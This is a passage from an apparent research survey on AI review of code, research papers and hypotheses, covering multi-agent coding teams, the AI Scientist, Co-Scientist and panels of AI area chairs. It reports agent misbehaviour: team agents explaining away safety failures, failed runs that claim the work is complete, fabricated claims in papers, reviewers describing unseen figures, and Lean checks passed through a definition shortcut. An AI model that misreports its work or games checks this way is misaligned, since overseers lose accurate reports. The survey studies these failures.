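
OpenAI's figures partly support this worry. The same model writes and reviews code in Codex, and developers acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code at every compute budget. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is still similarly effective on both. However, neither result includes a reviewer from another model family, so Codex's bugs may be harder for any reviewer to find.

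Outside reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment rejected more wrong code, but they also rejected more correct code, and the second increase was nearly as large. Yang and colleagues tested whether reviews from different models complement one another. Three such reviews combined found 59.8% of bugs, while three from GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 60.8%. Two of the three models in the mix came from OpenAI, so it was only mildly diverse. Paina and colleagues found that models from different companies report similar types of bug, and that these differ from the types maintainers fix.

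This evidence suggests that a model's reviewing ability matters more than who made it. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5 raised detection from 57.3% to 71.9%, a much larger gain than any mixture produced. For an agent's code, a team would still need to compare candidate reviewers on that agent's mistakes and measure their false alarms.

### One reviewer or several?

Clinton argues that several narrow reviewers work better than a single general one because they don't share blind spots and can catch one another's mistakes. He gives no measurements, and at Anthropic the reviewers are presumably all versions of Claude. Yang and colleagues compared several arrangements of GPT-5.6 Sol.

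| Arrangement | Bugs found | Findings per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| One reviewer, told to be comprehensive | 62.7% | 4.6 | $1.59 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 59.6% | 3.6 | $3.62 |
| Three independent reviews, combined | 60.8% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| Five independent reviews, combined | 62.0% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| A lead agent assigns parts to others | 58.5% | 3.6 | $6.44 |

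Adding reviewers helped a little, but giving one reviewer a different instruction helped as much as running five reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. The drawback is that for every 100 changes, the new instruction produced about 150 more findings but caught only five more known bugs. It didn't help Opus 5, which already reported many findings.

Cursor saw a similar result with Bugbot, which improved most when the company replaced the fixed sequence of passes with an agent that decides where to look. Several reviewers may still be worthwhile when a change is too large for one agent to read carefully, but these experiments didn't test that separately.

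### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Dividing work among agents can also leave the combined result unchecked. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams of agents that built software. A manager agent divided a task among eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

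Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents built programs whose sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and five points or less for two less capable models.

The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. A coder could not finish until its reviewer approved. None of the three arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either.

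When one coder was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, the share of cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team, averaged across models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models.

A language model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed cases. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. On average, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The gap fell to 4 points after the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried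 to fix it.

The explanation was weaker on a second task, building a news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, and the agents were building software, so the results may not carry over to teams that only review it. But a review with one agent for security, one for logic and one for edge cases divides the work similarly. A login change could pass all three checks and still fail when the whole site runs. Based on this experiment, it may help to have one agent, in addition to any specialists, run the complete program and have the authority to hold up the change.

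## Automated review of research papers and ideas

A reviewer of a research paper usually has only the finished text from which to judge whether the work is sound, new and worth publishing, whereas a code reviewer can run the program to check a suspected fault. Agents now write whole papers, so developers have automated paper review too. The best-known example is Sakana AI's AI Scientist.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

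Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe the latest published version. A user names a broad topic in machine learning, and the system works in four phases:

1. **Ideas.** A model proposes hypotheses with experimental plans. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. **Experiments.** The system writes its own code and develops it in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of what each component contributes. It tries many versions in parallel. A version fails if its code crashes, or if a model that inspects its graphs finds a fault such as a misleading axis. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next.
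3. **Writing.** A model writes the paper from the notes and graphs, and looks for literature to cite.
4. **Review.** An automated reviewer reads the PDF and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

Several verifiers act before the reviewer does. One is easy to satisfy because the code has to beat a baseline on metrics that the model itself chooses, though it chooses them before running the experiments.

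The reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the guidelines that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gives its human reviewers. It writes five reviews of each paper. Each review lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gives an overall score from 1 to 10 with a confidence level. The model then acts as the *area chair*, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews at a conference, and makes one decision. Because all five reviews come from the same model, they can share its mistakes.

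### The reviewer against human committees

The first version of the reviewer, introduced in *The AI Scientist* (2024), used GPT-4o. On 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, a large machine-learning conference, it agreed with the conference's decision 70% of the time. The human benchmark of 73% came from an experiment in which NeurIPS 2021 sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

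*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test, found that the reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system wrote. The reviewer did not simply favour its own system's work, but the test can't measure its precision because it accepted no papers.

Yamada and colleagues tested the newer reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini might have seen in training, and on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. In the table, the conference's decision is the ground truth.

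| Reviewer | Accepted papers it accepts (t) | Rejected papers it accepts (f) | t/f | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 2.8 | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 1.8 | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 1.6 | 66% |

The automated reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, and Yamada and colleagues conclude that it performs on a par with them. But it accepts far more papers, both good and bad, which the average does not show. If 32% of submissions deserve acceptance, a pass from the human committee raises the chance that a paper deserves it to 57%, and a pass from the automated reviewer raises it to 43%. If only 5% of an agent's papers were good enough, about 8% of those the automated reviewer passed would be.

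The automated reviewer's rejections are better evidence than its acceptances. On the 2025 papers, it rejected 48% of those the conference had rejected and 17% of those the conference had accepted, a ratio of 2.8. The human committee's ratio for rejections was 1.6. The automated reviewer would therefore be more useful for removing weak papers than for certifying good ones. The two conferences had different submissions, and the reviewer's error rates are uncertain by up to about ten points, so the exact ratios matter less than which is higher.

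The reviewer looks weaker when measured by plain accuracy. On the older papers it was right 65% of the time, the same as a rule that rejected every paper. On the 2025 papers it was right 63% of the time, compared with 56% for that rule.

Human opinion is also a very noisy ground truth. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviewers' ratings for 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 and found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. Whole committees agree more closely, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) gives a correlation of about 0.58 between the average scores of the two NeurIPS 2021 committees. It also cites an estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance, so the human standard partly reflects AI output.

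Newer models predict that standard better than a single reviewer does. On 99 of the ICLR 2027 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer. Accuracy depends heavily on the form of the answer. When GPT-6 Astra assessed pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper from ICLR 2026, its ratings put the accepted paper ahead 51% of the time, no better than chance, while its percentile scores did so 72% of the time.

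### One paper at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three papers generated by the AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' consent. The human reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One generated paper scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept". The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned from the start.

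This was the first time a fully AI-generated paper had passed such a review. The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at ICLR's main conference. The team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. One acceptance out of three is also weak evidence about the quality of the average generated paper. If three submissions each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the generated papers could have been average for that workshop or much worse.

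People also did part of the verification. The team did not edit the papers, but it chose the most promising outputs at each stage and picked the final three papers partly by checking that the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. So the workshop's reviewers never had to catch a paper whose code failed to implement its idea, which Yamada and colleagues list among the system's common failures.

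The researchers relied on the automated reviewer to compare models. Its scores rose with newer models and with more experiments per paper. Such scores become harder to interpret when a generator works to raise them. *Position*, an ICML paper that argues against using today's AI systems to review papers, found that asking a model to rewrite a paper could significantly increase its scores from AI reviewers. *AppliedScientist* (2026) studies a loop with this risk, in which an agent revises a paper up to five times and an AI reviewer both guides and scores the revisions. Its researchers therefore kept a separate set of reviews and scores hidden from the agent, to serve as held-out data.

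### Ranking hypotheses by debate

Other systems stop before the experiment and offer a ranked list of ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes Google's version, which runs on Gemini models. A scientist states a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses, a second criticises them with the help of web search, a third compares them in pairs, and a fourth improves them. The third agent compares the top-ranked hypotheses through a staged debate about their merits, then names a winner. In the researchers' tests, the debate format improved the rankings and reduced the model's bias towards hypotheses in one position in the prompt.

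The results feed an *Elo rating*, a system best known from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that rates language models in a similar way, gives the standard formulas. For hypotheses A and B with ratings R_A and R_B,

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

new R_A = R_A + K × (result − expected score),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one comparison can move a rating. Suppose A is new, with a rating of 1,200, B has 1,300, and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.36. If A wins, its rating rises to

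1,200 + 32 × (1 − 0.36) = 1,220.5,

and B's falls to 1,279.5. If A loses, it drops only to 1,188.5, because the ratings already favoured B.

When one hypothesis gains points, another loses the same number. A rating therefore only measures a hypothesis relative to the others in its tournament, and the top hypothesis in a pool of bad ideas would still be rated well above 1,200.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose the longer it worked. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses were eventually rated higher than those of other models and the experts' best guesses. But the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, which also provides the feedback it uses to write new hypotheses. The ratings would therefore rise if the hypotheses improved, but also if the system learned to write what its ranking agent tends to rank highly.

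Opinions from outside the loop help somewhat. In a blinded comparison on 11 goals, experts rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses highest for novelty and impact. Such ratings also have limits, because experts only partly agree. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 machine-generated research ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores matched the experts' about as well, at 0.59, except on soundness. The experts also agreed least on soundness, which is probably the quality that matters most for whether an idea will survive an experiment.

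Laboratory tests are much stronger evidence. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs, alone and in combination, that killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses relevant to patients. It also proposed targets for treating liver scarring that showed an effect in lab-grown liver tissue. Its hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species matched a finding that another group had made but not yet published.

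These results show that the system can produce hypotheses that hold up when tested. They are weaker evidence that the rating predicts success, because experts took part in all three projects and helped choose the drugs. To find out whether it does, someone would have to test both low-rated and high-rated hypotheses and compare how often each kind succeeds.

*CytoCoScientist* (2026) uses Elo ratings only to choose which biological hypotheses to test against patient data. A model compares the hypotheses in pairs, and the four with the highest ratings in each round go on to the test. The system records its prediction before seeing the numbers, checks that the data can be used to test it, and separately reports effects opposite to the predicted direction. A poor ranking therefore wastes a test, but it can't make a wrong hypothesis count as a finding.

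### Eight AI reviewers and about three people

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* reported that nine AI systems acting as area chairs unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected. They had read reviews written by other AI systems. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference's decision.

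In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They followed the conferences' own procedure (independent reviews, authors' replies, discussion and a final decision) and compared each stage with the human record.

All nine AI area chairs disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. The striking case is therefore not a one-off, though it isn't typical. These figures count only unanimous disagreements, so a typical AI area chair must have disagreed with the conference at least that often, and probably more.

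The comparison between the two figures somewhat favors the human reviews, because the conference based its decisions on them. Not every disagreement is an error, either, since two human committees at NeurIPS 2021 reached different decisions on 27% of papers.

The scores provide clearer evidence that the models share mistakes. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another person did, but eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If k equally good reviewers make errors with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, their average is worth

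k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers, a ρ between 0.24 and 0.33 gives a value between 3.0 and 2.4. Adding more models could never push it above 1/ρ, which is between three and about four. This calculation treats human errors as independent, which is too generous to people, but Mueller and colleagues did find that the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

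After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. None of the six remedies tested, which included more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

Even together, the eight models missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. That measure doesn't count valid concerns that only the models raised, and there may be many. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs.

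In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could consult each paper's code and the wider literature. GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the best human review on 48.6% of papers. The AI reviewers raised important, well-supported points more often than the best human reviewers did, but the scientists judged a fair number of the AI reviewers' points wrong or unclear.

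These findings are compatible, because a review can contain useful comments and still have an unreliable score. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review within a day. These reviews offered comments but no score or recommendation to accept or reject, and human reviewers still reviewed every paper.

### Checks that need more than the text

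Even an excellent reader can't tell from a well-written paper whether its experiment took place.

| Question | What a reviewer needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the paper's numbers agree with one another? | The paper and some arithmetic |
| Did the experiment run to the end? | The logs of the run |
| Are the reported results the ones it produced? | The logs and result files |
| Does the code implement the method in the paper? | The code |
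| Does the result repeat? | The code and data, and a new run |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers described figures they had never received, missed errors and gave inflated scores. When they did receive the figures, they caught fewer errors and gave slightly higher scores.

Simple computation can settle some numerical questions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into real papers in astrophysics and machine learning to see which ones AI reviewers would catch. When a reviewer reported a numerical error, one model call turned the report into a calculation, a second confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper, and an ordinary program ran the calculation.

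To answer questions about the experiment itself, a reviewer needs its records, and an agent's own account is a poor substitute. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) collects several tests from 2026. In one, ten models attempted complete scientific workflows in Claude Code, and three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. In another, human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had already passed an automated review.

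Automatic verifiers do much better when they receive execution logs. With the logs, they detected nearly all the failures that researchers had deliberately introduced into experiments. They were less good at noticing when a paper described a different method from the one in its code. A crash is easy to see in a log, but finding such a mismatch requires the verifier to understand both the paper and the code.

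Some agents go further and redo the work. One tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Some of these concerns may not reflect errors in the papers, since an agent can fail to reproduce a correct result. In a 2026 benchmark, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. But agents are improving quickly at such tasks. On the hardest part of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce computational results, the top score rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025.

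A formal check can fail if nobody examines what it is checking. In one group of collaborating research agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, not because the agents had found real proofs. Listing the axioms the proofs used would not have exposed this, because the shortcut changed the meaning of the statement being proved.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran groups of agents on problems in optimisation and physical science, and had a fresh agent review every result. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

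The AI Scientist's reviewer receives only the paper's PDF, although the system keeps much of what a stricter reviewer would need. For every version of an experiment, it stores the code, any error messages, the running time and the measured results. It also repeats some experiments with new random seeds.
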